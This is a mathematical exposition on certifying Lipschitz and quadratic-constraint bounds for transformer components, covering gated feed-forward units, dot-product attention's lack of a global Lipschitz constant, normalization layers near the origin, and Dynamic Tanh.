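LipSDP does not apply directly to these layers because it was built for affine maps followed by coordinatewise activations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that the layers' two-branch product lies outside this class.

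Quadratic growth also causes problems in training, especially in low-precision arithmetic. According to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), long training with weight decay tends to align the weights of the two branches, which moves the unit towards the worst case g = u. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that a scaled variant, SmoothSwiGLU, stabilized 8-bit training runs that had diverged. Clipping is another remedy, and *PowLU* (2026) includes a clipped SwiGLU among its baselines. If a design clips both factors to [−R, R], the local bound derived next holds globally.

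### Constraints on a bounded region

Suppose that |q| and |k| are at most R. Let q̄ and k̄ be the averages of the two values that each factor takes. Multiplying out confirms that

Δy = k̄Δq + q̄Δk.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |Δy| is at most √(q̄² + k̄²) times the length of (Δq, Δk), and the averages are at most R in size. So

2R²(Δq² + Δk²) − Δy² ≥ 0,

and the incremental gain is at most √2·R, which is 14.1 for R = 10. Near q = k = R the product really is this steep, so the constant cannot be lowered. It also holds for the inner product of two vectors of length at most R, before attention divides by the square root of the query dimension.

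For SwiGLU with R = 10, the largest slope is again 14.1. For GLU, only u has to be bounded, and the largest slope is about 2.55 when |u| ≤ 10.

This constraint adds no information beyond the Lipschitz constant. In *Quadratic Constraints for Local Stability Analysis of Quadratic Systems*, Liao, Hemati and Seiler (2022) give tighter constraints for analyses around a fixed point at zero. On the disc q² + k² ≤ R², the standard constraint on the product y = qk is y² ≤ (R²/4)(q² + k²). It is exact where |q| = |k| on the edge of the disc but loose where one factor is zero. At q = 0, for example, it allows |y| up to R|k|/2, although the product is zero. Liao et al. add y² ≤ R²q² and y² ≤ R²k², which force y to zero where either factor is zero.

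They tested the constraints by certifying a disc of starting points from which a system returns to rest. For a system with two variables, the extra constraints increased the certified radius from 2.74 to 3.52; the true limit, estimated by simulation, is near 4.95. For a system with three variables, these constraints and some related ones increased it from 0.72 to 1.34, against an upper limit of 2.43. The improvement was small for a four-variable model of a fluid flow.

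### Tighter descriptions and their costs

The constraint y² ≤ R²q² also follows from treating k as an unknown, possibly time-varying gain with |k| ≤ R and ignoring its dependence on the input. Control engineers call this a parameter-varying description, and it is a common way to handle input-dependent recurrences. It requires a bound on k but not on q, and it adds little to the semidefinite program. But it suits gain bounds better than Lipschitz bounds, because two different inputs generally produce different values of k. The difference between their outputs then includes the term q̄Δk, which again requires a bound on q.

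This description applies without extra assumptions to the product w = pv of an attention weight p and a value vector v. Since p lies between 0 and 1, wᵀ(v − w) ≥ 0.

McCormick envelopes bound the product y = qk using an interval for each factor. If q ≥ a and k ≥ b, then (q − a)(k − b) ≥ 0, and expanding gives y ≥ bq + ak − ab, which is linear in q, k and y. The other three pairs of endpoints give three more inequalities. Together, the four inequalities are the tightest convex description of one product over a rectangle, and a linear program can use them. Their largest error is a quarter of the rectangle's area. For −10 ≤ q, k ≤ 10 this is 100, so at q = k = 0 they allow any y from −100 to 100. Halving both intervals divides the error by four, but covering the original square then takes four cases.

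A logit in GPT-2 small adds up 64 such products, and verifiers usually bound them one at a time, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes. The sum of these bounds can be very loose. If we know only that the query and the key each have length at most R, then each coordinate lies between −R and R, and the 64 separate bounds add up to 64R², while the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the whole sum by R². *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) left tight convex bounds for the bilinear part of attention to future work.

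Sum-of-squares methods keep the product as an exact polynomial. They prove that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares, and they work on any region defined by polynomial inequalities. Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak (2026), in *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, extend them to functions such as tanh and the exponential by enclosing those functions between polynomials. The size of the problem grows combinatorially with the number of variables and the degree. One query and one key of GPT-2 small have 128 coordinates in total, and a general polynomial of degree four in that many variables needs a matrix with 8,385 rows.

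Ataei takes an intermediate approach for a whole attention head. His relaxation introduces a matrix of new variables that represent the products of token changes and attention weights, and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, as a matrix of true products would. Each token must stay within a ball or a box. The error shrinks with the square of that region's radius, and on GPT-2 small the bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard linear methods. When the query varied, the median solving time was 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen.

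Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for an attention head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if both vary in boxes. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. He also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range for all heads in which the logit between the two tokens varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time.

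### Quadratic terms that conserve energy

Fluid dynamics offers a class of quadratic terms that satisfy a useful constraint globally. The equations of an incompressible flow contain products of velocities, which in many settings move energy between different motions without creating or destroying any. In a simplified model with state x, the equations read ẋ = Ax + N(x), where N is quadratic and

xᵀN(x) = 0 for every x.

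One of the small models in *An input-output inspired method for permissible perturbation amplitude* (Liu and Gayme, 2020) has N(u, v) = (−v², uv). Each entry grows quadratically, but u·(−v²) + v·(uv) = 0. The scaling argument for a single product does not rule this out, because the identity involves two outputs whose contributions cancel.

Kalur, Seiler and Hemati (2020), in *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints*, write the identity as a quadratic constraint that holds with equality, so its multiplier may have either sign. Because of the identity, the energy ‖x‖² changes at the rate xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)x, which does not depend on N. They used this constraint to prove that every disturbance in a four-variable model of turbulence dies out up to a Reynolds number of 20, the known threshold. The Reynolds number measures the strength of a fluid's inertia relative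 to its viscosity. Above the threshold, they add local constraints of the form Nᵢ(x)² ≤ cᵢR²‖x‖², valid for ‖x‖ ≤ R.

Liu and Gayme tightened these local constraints and compared them with sum-of-squares on a nine-variable model. Preparing the sum-of-squares programs took 657,837 seconds, more than a week, compared with 197 seconds for the quadratic constraints. However, the quadratic constraints certified only much smaller disturbances as safe. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, Liu and Gayme's fitted formulas give a safe disturbance of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with quadratic constraints and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ with sum-of-squares. A formula from earlier simulations gives 5 × 10⁻⁴.

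We can check whether gated units or attention have a similar identity by using a test from *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The test looks for any matrix S with xᵀSN(x) = 0 for every x. The left side is a cubic polynomial whose coefficients depend linearly on S, so finding S only requires solving linear equations.

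Consider a ReGLU layer, with token x as a row and dⱼ for row j of the output matrix D. The quantity that has to vanish is

F(x)Sxᵀ = Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ)·uⱼ·(dⱼSxᵀ).

If no other gate shares the boundary gⱼ = 0, exactly one term switches on when x crosses it. The other active terms form a polynomial that is zero on one side of the boundary and therefore zero everywhere. The new term must then also be zero, which means dⱼS = 0. This holds for every hidden unit, so S must be zero if the rows of D span the whole space, as one would expect with more hidden units than token coordinates. SwiGLU and GEGLU approach ReGLU for large inputs, so they have no such identity either. A bilinear layer can have one, but only for special weights, such as those that give (−v², uv).

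Attention fails even sooner. With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself and its output is x₁V. For x₁VSx₁ᵀ to vanish at every x₁, the matrix B = VS must be skew-symmetric, so that xBxᵀ = 0 for all x. The second token's contribution is then p·x₁Bx₂ᵀ, where p > 0 is the weight it puts on the first token. This vanishes for all tokens only if B = 0, and then S ignores everything that the head writes. (The argument assumes the same S for every token.)

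Even if a layer satisfied xᵀF(x) = 0, the identity would be less useful than it is for a fluid. A transformer adds F(x) in one finite step, so the squared length would still grow by ‖F(x)‖². With F from the fluid example, this step moves the point (0, 10) to (−100, 10) and increases its length from 10 to about 100.5.

### Keeping the signals in the region

We can use a local constraint to analyze a system only while the signals stay in the region where the constraint holds. Consider the loop x⁺ = x/2 + x², where x⁺ is the next value of x. If |x| ≤ 0.4, then x² ≤ 0.4|x|, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x| and the state shrinks. If the loop starts at 0.6, the next values are about 0.66, 0.77 and 0.97, and the state grows without limit. The 0.9 bound doesn't apply to this run because x never enters the region |x| ≤ 0.4. It is circular to assume that the signals are small, derive a gain bound from that assumption,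 and then use the bound to prove that they are small.

In fluid models, choosing a suitable starting point avoids the circular argument. Kalur and colleagues take a region in which a measure of energy stays below a fixed level and suppose that a trajectory starting inside it leaves. The local constraints hold until the trajectory first reaches the boundary, so the energy falls until then and cannot reach the boundary level. A discrete-time model has no such first moment, so the proof must show that each step from the region lands in the region again. In the loop above, this holds for the region |x| ≤ 0.4.

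Outside inputs must also be limited. If the loop receives an input e, so that x⁺ = x/2 + x² + e, then |x| ≤ 0.25 and |e| ≤ 1/16 guarantee |x⁺| ≤ 0.25. A constant input slightly above 1/16 drives the state to infinity. *Iterative, Small-Signal L2 Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Constrained Systems* (2023) combines its gain bound with a cap on the input and a barrier function that proves the state cannot leave the region.

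The energy identity can also bound trajectories. Where it holds, the cubic part of the energy balance disappears, and if the remaining quadratic part is negative, energy falls whenever the state is large enough. Every trajectory then ends up in a bounded set, called a trapping region. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compute such sets as ellipsoids. When the identity holds only approximately, *Extending the trapping theorem to provide local stability guarantees* (2024) obtains guarantees only for a limited range of starting points.

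In a single pass through a transformer, one can bound the signals layer by layer without circular reasoning, but the bounds may grow very quickly. If both factors of a gated unit are bounded by 10, its output is bounded by 100. If the layers between products preserve these bounds, two more products raise the bound to 10⁴ and then 10⁸. Normalization prevents this growth by bounding the size of the tokens each sublayer receives, however large they were before.

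## Why dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

An attention head applies softmax to dot products. The dot products can grow without limit, but the softmax weights stay between 0 and 1, so the head's output grows no faster than its input. The output can still be extremely sensitive to small changes in the input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

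### The variance in the Jacobian

Take the head f(X) = softmax(XAXᵀ)XV. Write xᵢ for token i, pᵢⱼ for the weight it puts on token j, and mᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ for the resulting average, so that output i is mᵢV. Now move token i alone by a small row vector ε. To first order, output i changes by

εACᵢV + pᵢᵢ(xᵢAεᵀ)(xᵢ − mᵢ)V + pᵢᵢεV,

where Cᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)ᵀ(xⱼ − mᵢ) is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights of token i.

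The three terms arise because token i supplies a query, a key and a value. The first comes from the query. Changing the query changes logit j by εAxⱼᵀ. The softmax Jacobian diag(p) − ppᵀ converts the logit changes into weight changes, which then multiply the tokens. The tokens therefore enter twice, as keys and as values, and Cᵢ grows with the square of their spread. Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 doesn't prevent this growth, because it limits only the step from logits to weights.

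To make the first term large, set xᵢ = 0. All its logits are then zero, wherever the other tokens are, so every weight is 1/n. The second term vanishes and the third is εV/n. Put one other token at tu, for a fixed row vector u and a number t, and leave the rest at zero. The first term becomes

((n − 1)/n²) · t² · (εAuᵀ)uV.

If A and V are both nonzero, some u satisfies Auᵀ ≠ 0 and uV ≠ 0, because the vectors that violate either condition lie in two proper subspaces, which can't together fill the whole space. With this u and a suitable ε, the change in the output grows like t². A Lipschitz constant would have to be at least as large as the Jacobian's norm at every input, so no finite constant is enough. The argument needs at least two tokens, because with one token the head is the linear map xV.

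Kim and colleagues use the same argument, with the other tokens spread out arbitrarily. They also show that adding biases does not give attention a global Lipschitz constant. With a query bias, the zero token no longer has a zero query, but if the query matrix has full rank, some other token does, and the proof starts from that one. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that a key bias has no effect, since it adds the same number to every logit in a row. The argument also works under a causal mask if token i is placed last, where it still attends to every other token.

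The step from one head to several needs more care than the original proof takes. Kim and colleagues assume only that the weight matrices are nonzero and treat the result for several heads as immediate. But two heads with the same A and opposite V sum to zero, and the zero map has a Lipschitz constant. When xᵢ = 0, every head has uniform attention weights, so the term to check is t² times Σₕ(εAₕuᵀ)uVₕ. The layer has no Lipschitz constant if this sum is nonzero for some u and ε. Trained weights would have to satisfy an exact set of equations for the sum to be zero for every u and ε.

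### Three tokens

The smallest example with some symmetry has three one-dimensional tokens, 0, t and −t, and A = V = 1. The first token gives each token a weight of 1/3, so its output is 0. The variance of the tokens under these weights is 2t²/3, and the value term adds 1/3. The sensitivity of the first output to the first token is therefore

1/3 + 2t²/3,

which is 1 at t = 1, 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100.

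We can also check this without derivatives. If the first token is s instead of 0, its output is

f₁(s) = (s·exp(s²) + t·exp(st) − t·exp(−st)) / (exp(s²) + exp(st) + exp(−st)).

For t = 10, moving s from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 5.76, and moving it to 0.3 raises the output to 9.45. Beyond that the output rises little, because almost all the weight is on the token at 10. More generally, moving s from 0 to 1/t raises the output by about 0.58t, which is 0.58t² times the change in the input.

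Adding tokens makes the example slightly steeper. Castin and colleagues keep one token at zero and split the rest between R and −R along one axis, which brings the variance close to R². They prove that the variance cannot exceed R² for any weighting of tokens within distance R of the origin.

Dot-product attention therefore satisfies no global incremental quadratic constraint with a negative definite output block, since any such constraint would imply a global Lipschitz bound. Adding a residual connection doesn't change this, because if X + f(X) had a Lipschitz constant L, the attention map f would have one of at most L + 1.

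The lack of a global bound can cause problems at moderate inputs too. Kim and colleagues tried to recover X from Y = X + cf(X) by repeating the step X ← Y − cf(X), which converges if cf has a Lipschitz constant below 1. They used 64 tokens of dimension 64, one of them zero and the others random, with c between 0.5 and 0.9. The iteration failed for dot-product attention, but for small enough c it succeeded for their alternative, L2 attention, which computes logits from distances. The failure alone does not prove that the dot-product map is non-invertible, although they conclude that it is. In the three-token example at t = 10, the first output of X + cf(X) rises with slope 1 + 67c, which does not prevent local inversion, but the iteration multiplies a small error by about −67c and diverges.

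### A finite gain

The output itself can't grow in this way. Each output is a weighted average of the vectors xⱼV, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. No output is longer than the longest of these vectors:

maxᵢ ‖output i‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · maxⱼ ‖xⱼ‖,

where ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V stretches a vector.

For the whole matrix, start from the fact that the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths:

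‖output i‖² ≤ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ‖xⱼV‖².

Summing over i gives token j the coefficient cⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ, the total attention that it receives. This is at most n, because each of the n tokens gives it a weight of at most 1. Hence

‖f(X)‖ ≤ √n · ‖V‖ · ‖X‖

in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The matrix A has dropped out, so the bound holds for any logits, with or without a mask or rotary embeddings. (A value bias adds the same fixed vector to every output.)

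The factor √n arises because every token can attend to the same one. If attention is uniform, every cⱼ is 1 and the gain is at most ‖V‖. With the tokens 10, 1, 1 and 1 and A = V = 1, however, all four tokens put nearly all their weight on the first, so every output is close to 10. The output norm is about 20.0 and the input norm is about 10.15, which gives a ratio of 1.97, just under √4 = 2.

The bound can be written as the quadratic constraint n‖V‖²‖X‖² − ‖f(X)‖² ≥ 0. This constraint holds for every input and has a negative definite output block, but no incremental constraint for this layer has both properties. Similarly, the scalar function x·sin²(x) is bounded in magnitude by |x| but has no global Lipschitz constant.

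Kim and colleagues found that a trained dot-product layer produced a much wider range of outputs than a trained L2 layer, and they attributed this to the dot-product layer's large Jacobian. The Jacobian can be only part of the reason, because a steep head can push its outputs at most to the edge of the convex hull, and the size of the hull depends only on the tokens and the value matrix.

### What each bound can certify

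Fazlyab and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant of a neural-network controller bounds its gain. Attention shows that the converse is false, and a feedback loop makes the practical difference visible. Let the state be three scalar tokens, and let

X⁺ = 0.9·f(X) + E,

where A = V = 1 and E is a constant input. The largest token in f(X) is no larger than the largest token in X. With E = 0, every state therefore shrinks by at least a tenth per step and tends to zero. This is a small-gain argument, which proves stability by showing that the gain around the loop is below 1.

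With E = (0, 1, −1), the same reasoning shows that if all tokens start between −10 and 10, they stay in that range, since 0.9 · 10 + 1 = 10. It does not show that different starting states converge. From (0.001, 10, −10), the first token moves to about 0.06, then 3.4, then 9, where it remains. From (−0.001, 10, −10), it goes to −9 instead. The initial difference of 0.002 grows to 18 and stays there, although the gain bound is correct at every step.

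An incremental gain below 1 would have ruled this out, because any two runs with the same E would then approach each other. Proving that states near a prescribed equilibrium X\* converge to it requires only a weaker inequality, for pairs of inputs in which one is X\*, as Hashemi and colleagues spell out for a linear system with a neural-network controller. Attention has a finite gain around any fixed X\*, because the function is smooth near X\* and its output grows at most linearly far away. But around (0, t, −t) this gain is at least 1/3 + 2t²/3, so no single bound covers every X\*. One has to know roughly where the equilibrium is before choosing the constraint, whereas the cocoercivity of softmax holds with the same constant around every equilibrium.

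Proving robustness to changes in a prompt also requires an incremental bound. Suppose a model's highest score exceeds the second highest by some margin, and we want to show that small changes to the token vectors don't change the order. A gain bound limits the size of both outputs and therefore their difference, but this limit does not shrink with the change in the input. In the three-token example at t = 10, it allows the first output to move by 20 however little the input moves. A Lipschitz constant would give a limit proportional to the change in the input.

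### Whether real inputs matter less

A token with a query of exactly zero, surrounded by enormous tokens, is unlikely to occur in practice, and Castin and colleagues make this precise. They fix an arrangement of tokens, multiply all of them by R, and let R grow. For almost every arrangement, the Jacobian's norm is eventually at most about √n‖V‖, which does not depend on R. This is because each token's attention weight concentrates on a single token, so the softmax stops responding to small changes in its input. The exceptions, in which some token has a tie for its largest logit, form a set of volume zero.

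The three-token example shows the same effect. With t = 10, the first output has a slope of 67 when the first token is 0, but only 0.009 when it is 1.

However, this does not yield a Lipschitz constant. The slope changes continuously, so it is also high in a neighbourhood of each exceptional arrangement. For t = 10, the slope stays above half its maximum for all first tokens between −0.12 and 0.12. Larger values of t make this interval narrower and the slope inside it higher. The limit of large R is also not a good model of trained attention, as Castin and colleagues acknowledge, because real tokens usually spread their weight over several others. And the fact that random inputs are rarely steep gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the input.

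Normalization is a better reason to discount the extreme cases. It bounds the length of every token that reaches an attention head, so t cannot go to infinity, and the head has a Lipschitz constant on a ball of inputs. But real tokens are long enough for the head to be steep at some inputs inside that ball. Castin and colleagues estimated the squared token length times an eigenvalue of A, with some adjustment for its sign, at roughly 100 to 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2. The corresponding product in the three-token example is t², which is 100 at t = 10. Castin and colleagues also built inputs for BERT from two clusters of tokens of realistic length, and the local Lipschitz constant grew faster with context length on these inputs than on real text.

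A token of normal length can have a zero query. In GPT-2 small, A has rank at most 64, so the tokens x with xA = 0 form a subspace of at least 704 of the 768 dimensions (ignoring biases).

To turn the objection into a certificate, one first has to name a region and prove that the tokens entering the head stay inside it. Measurements on sample texts are not enough. The Jacobian bound must then hold throughout the region, including at points that no real text produces. Yudin and colleagues offer a bound for a single input,

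‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖),

where P is the matrix of attention weights, Jᵢ is the softmax Jacobian for token i, and every norm is the largest stretching factor. At (0, 10, −10) it gives 134, twice the true value. At (1, 10, −10) and (−1, 10, −10) it gives only 1.5, close to the true value of 1.4. Yet between these last two inputs the first token changes by 2 and its output by 20, a ratio of 10. Both inputs are in gentle territory, but the straight line between them crosses the steep part.

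The Jacobian bound must therefore hold at all realistic inputs and on the line segments between them, or more simply on a convex region that contains them all. Castin and colleagues state the link between Jacobians and Lipschitz constants for any connected region, but it can fail if the region is not convex. This matters here because normalized tokens lie on the surface of an ellipsoid, which is connected but not convex.

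Kim and colleagues considered bounding the inputs instead of changing the attention formula. They noted that the resulting finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and that the input region for each layer depends on the weights of the layers before it. Forcing all inputs into a fixed box with a sigmoid would remove this dependence, but the gradients vanish where the sigmoid is flat.

The finite gain does make it possible to compute the regions without circular reasoning. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers without layer normalization. It first bounds the size of the activations layer by layer, using the norms of the value and output matrices for attention, and then computes a Lipschitz bound for each layer on inputs of that size. For a model with 145 million parameters that matched the accuracy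 of a standard baseline, the final bound was 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation observed on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but they had no proof that it always does, so the observation did not lower the certified bound.

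## Layer normalization and RMSNorm near the origin

Both normalization layers divide a token by its own size, so they are most sensitive to tokens that have almost no size. RMSNorm computes γ ⊙ x/s, where

s = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

is the root mean square of the token's coordinates, apart from the small constant ε. Common values of ε are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean. If P = I − **11**ᵀ/d is the projection that does this, then

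LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ Px/σ + β, with σ = √(‖Px‖²/d + ε),

where β is a learned shift. LayerNorm is therefore RMSNorm applied to the centred token Px, plus a constant, and most proofs need only the RMSNorm case.

### The slope at different token sizes

Leave out γ for now and write ν(x) = x/s. Differentiating gives the Jacobian

(1/s)(I − xxᵀ/(ds²)).

RMSNorm multiplies a small change perpendicular to x by 1/s. For a change along x, the factor is (1/s)(1 − ‖x‖²/(ds²)), which equals ε/s³ because ‖x‖²/d = s² − ε. These two factors are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which is symmetric. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives the corresponding result for LayerNorm, which has an additional eigenvalue of zero because adding a constant to every coordinate doesn't change its output.

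For a token with a root mean square of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the Jacobian of ν has eigenvalues of about 1 perpendicular to the token and 0.00001 along it, so lengthening the token barely changes the output. Both eigenvalues are largest at x = 0, where they equal 1/√ε. This is the global Lipschitz constant of ν, about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

The steep region is small. When the input token has a root mean square of 0.01, the output already has a root mean square of 0.95, and the slope in directions perpendicular to the token has fallen to 95. When the input root mean square is 0.1, that slope is about 10.

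Without ε, RMSNorm would map x to √d·x/‖x‖, which jumps from −√d·u to √d·u as x passes through the origin along a unit vector u. Castin and colleagues define both layer normalization and RMSNorm without ε. To bound RMSNorm followed by attention, they suggest applying their attention bound to tokens of length 1, with adjusted weights. This bounds attention on normalized tokens but not the two layers together, because the projection onto the sphere is not Lipschitz near zero.

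### A convex potential

Like softmax, ν is the gradient of a convex function, namely

φ(x) = d·√(‖x‖²/d + ε).

Its second derivatives form the Jacobian above, whose eigenvalues are positive. The Baillon–Haddad theorem then makes ν cocoercive:

⟨Δy, Δx⟩ ≥ √ε · ‖Δy‖².

With ε = 10⁻⁵ the factor is 0.003, compared with 2 for softmax, so this constraint is very weak. A direct calculation gives a much better one. Take two inputs with sizes s₁ and s₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂. Since each input is its size times its output,

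Δx = s₁y₁ − s₂y₂ = ½(s₁ + s₂)Δy + ½(s₁ − s₂)(y₁ + y₂),

and the inner product with Δy is

⟨Δy, Δx⟩ = ½(s₁ + s₂)‖Δy‖² + ½(s₁ − s₂)(‖y₁‖² − ‖y₂‖²).

But ‖y‖² = d(1 − ε/s²), which grows with s, so the last term can't be negative. This leaves

⟨Δy, Δx⟩ ≥ ½(s₁ + s₂)‖Δy‖².

The global constraint is the special case in which both inputs are near zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖Δy‖ is also at most 2‖Δx‖/(s₁ + s₂).

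Before the scale γ is applied, LayerNorm satisfies the same inequalities with σ in place of s. Its unscaled outputs sum to zero, so their inner product with Δx equals their inner product with PΔx. The shift β cancels when two outputs are subtracted.

The learned scale breaks cocoercivity unless all its entries are equal and positive. Take γ = (1, 4) and a negligible ε. Moving the token (1, −1) slightly in the direction (2, −1) moves the scaled output in the direction (1, 4), and the inner product of the two directions is −2. A certificate should therefore apply the constraint to ν and treat γ as a separate linear map, which a semidefinite program handles exactly. In a block that normalizes before each sublayer, one can also merge γ into the next matrices, as Castin and colleagues do for queries, keys and values.

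### Keeping tokens away from zero

If s ≥ r for every token that reaches the layer, the Lipschitz constant of ν on those tokens is at most 1/r. This follows from the inequality for pairs of inputs, which does not involve the points between them. A bound on the Jacobian alone would not be enough, because the set of tokens with s ≥ r is not convex, as the line segment from x to −x passes through the origin.

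A robustness proof for a given prompt needs even less, because one of the two inputs is the known token. A forward pass gives this token's size s₁, and the factor is at most 2/s₁ wherever the other input lies. For a token with a root mean square of 1, this bound is 2, compared with 1/√ε ≈ 316. The worst case moves the token just past the origin, which reverses the output. The constant 1/√ε matters only when both inputs are free, as in a global Lipschitz bound or a proof that any two runs of a feedback loop converge.

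How could one certify a lower bound on s for all prompts? In the first layer it is a finite check. GPT-2 adds one of 50,257 token vectors to one of 1,024 position vectors, and a computer can go through all 51 million sums. After that it gets harder, because a sublayer's output could cancel what was there before. By the convex-hull bound on attention, a head with value matrix Vₕ adds a vector of length at most √d · max|γⱼ| · ‖Vₕ‖, ignoring shifts. An attention sublayer can thus reduce a token's root mean square by at most

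c = max|γⱼ| · Σₕ ‖Vₕ‖.

With twelve heads and all these norms equal to 1, c is 12. A token would need a root mean square above 12 for this argument to guarantee that it stays away from zero through a single sublayer, so the argument is impractical for early layers.

Changing the model is easier, and one way is to raise ε. At ε = 0.01, the largest slope is 10, and the output for a token with a root mean square of 1 is only 0.5% shorter. Smaller tokens change more, so the modified model would need testing and perhaps some retraining. Another way is to give every token an extra coordinate, fixed at a value b, that no sublayer can overwrite. The sum of squares would then always include b², which has the same effect as adding b²/d to ε (if the divisor stays d), so one may as well raise ε directly.

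Measurements suggest that tokens are usually far from zero, especially in deep layers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, recorded the inputs of normalization layers in trained vision, speech and image-generation models. In a vision transformer, some coordinates exceeded 50 in magnitude. Their plots for two vision models show inverse standard deviations of very roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which are also the typical slopes of normalization at those inputs. The standard deviation tended to be larger in deeper layers. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, describe the same growth with depth in language models and attribute unstable training to it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) derives explicit bounds on the growth of hidden states in trained transformers. Neither typical sizes nor limits on growth give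 a lower bound on s, because that requires knowing the smallest token that any prompt can produce.

### Attention with normalized inputs

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but RMSNorm followed by attention has one. RMSNorm outputs tokens of length at most R = √d · max|γⱼ|, however long the input tokens are. (LayerNorm adds the length of β to this bound.) Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on the set of tokens within that distance of the origin, which is convex and so contains the line segment between any two normalized inputs. The Lipschitz constant of the composition is therefore at most the product of RMSNorm's constant and attention's constant on this set.

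For the second step, move every token by at most δ. If the attention weights stayed fixed, each output would move by at most ‖V‖δ. The weights do change, because to first order each logit xᵢAxⱼᵀ moves by at most 2R‖A‖δ. Softmax has constant 1 from the max norm to the ℓ₁ norm, so the changes in one token's weights add up to no more than 2R‖A‖δ in absolute value. They multiply vectors of length at most R‖V‖. Altogether the output moves by at most

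‖V‖(1 + 2R²‖A‖) · δ.

Adding up the heads and including the residual connection gives a constant for the whole sublayer:

1 + (max|γⱼ|/√ε) · Σₕ ‖Vₕ‖(1 + 2R²‖Aₕ‖).

Emadi proves a bound of this form for complete layers with separate query, key, value and output matrices. Emadi measures a change by the token that moves most, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens, n. Castin and colleagues' bound for attention on a ball grows with √n in the Frobenius norm, so the combined constant is finite for each fixed n. The same three steps apply to a SwiGLU layer, since normalized inputs also bound both factors of each gated unit.

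As an example, consider a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, where d = 768, ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = **1**, there are no biases, and the query, key and merged value matrices all have norm 1. Dividing by √64 allows ‖A‖ up to 1/8, so a head on normalized tokens has constant 1 + 2 · 768/8 = 193. Including normalization raises this to about 61,000. With twelve heads the sublayer's constant is about 730,000, and multiplying over twelve blocks gives 10⁷⁰, even without counting the feed-forward layers. These weights are not extreme, since R²‖A‖ is 96 here, near the low end of Castin and colleagues' estimates of a similar quantity for BERT and GPT-2.

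A single head can reach about a third of its constant of 61,000. This happens, for example, when the first token is zero and two others are very long and point in opposite directions, so that they normalize to nearly √d·u and −√d·u. If A multiplies u by 1/8 and V leaves it unchanged, the first output has slope 1/3 + 2 · 768/(3 · 8) ≈ 64 with respect to the normalized first token, and about 20,000 with respect to the token itself. A better proof could therefore lower the constant by at most a factor of three. The product over twelve blocks may be much looser, since it combines the worst cases of all the blocks. The region near the origin accounts for 30 of the product's 70 orders of magnitude, so the product would still be about 10⁴⁰ if normalization had slope 1 everywhere.

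The placement of the normalization also matters. In the original transformer it comes after the residual connection, so its slope also multiplies the part of the signal that bypasses attention, and the first layer receives token vectors of any length. Emadi's bound for that design excludes the first layer and contains the factor 1/√ε twice per block, with nothing added to it. Normalizing only the output of a sublayer, as OLMo 2 does, does not by itself give a global bound. In the three-token example of attention on 0, t and −t, the output is zero where the slope is about 2t²/3, so normalizing the output multiplies a slope that grows without bound in t by 1/√ε.

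### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

Zhu and colleagues noticed that when they plotted the inputs of deeper LayerNorm layers against the outputs, the points formed an S-shaped curve. For one token the relation is a straight line, but long tokens get flatter lines than short ones, and together these make the S. They replaced normalization with such a curve, applied to each coordinate:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

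where α is a single learned number per layer. They call this Dynamic Tanh.

This simplifies certificates considerably. If α is positive, tanh(αx) has slopes between 0 and α, so every coordinate satisfies an ordinary slope restriction with its own multiplier, and LipSDP can treat it as one more activation function. There is no division, and the slope at zero is just α. The outputs still lie in a box, which keeps the tokens within the same distance R of the origin as RMSNorm does. In the bound for normalized attention, α replaces 1/√ε. At α = 0.5, the usual starting value outside language models, the example's bound falls from 10⁷⁰ to about 10³⁷. That is still useless as a certificate, but the remaining factor comes from attention and from multiplying layer by layer.

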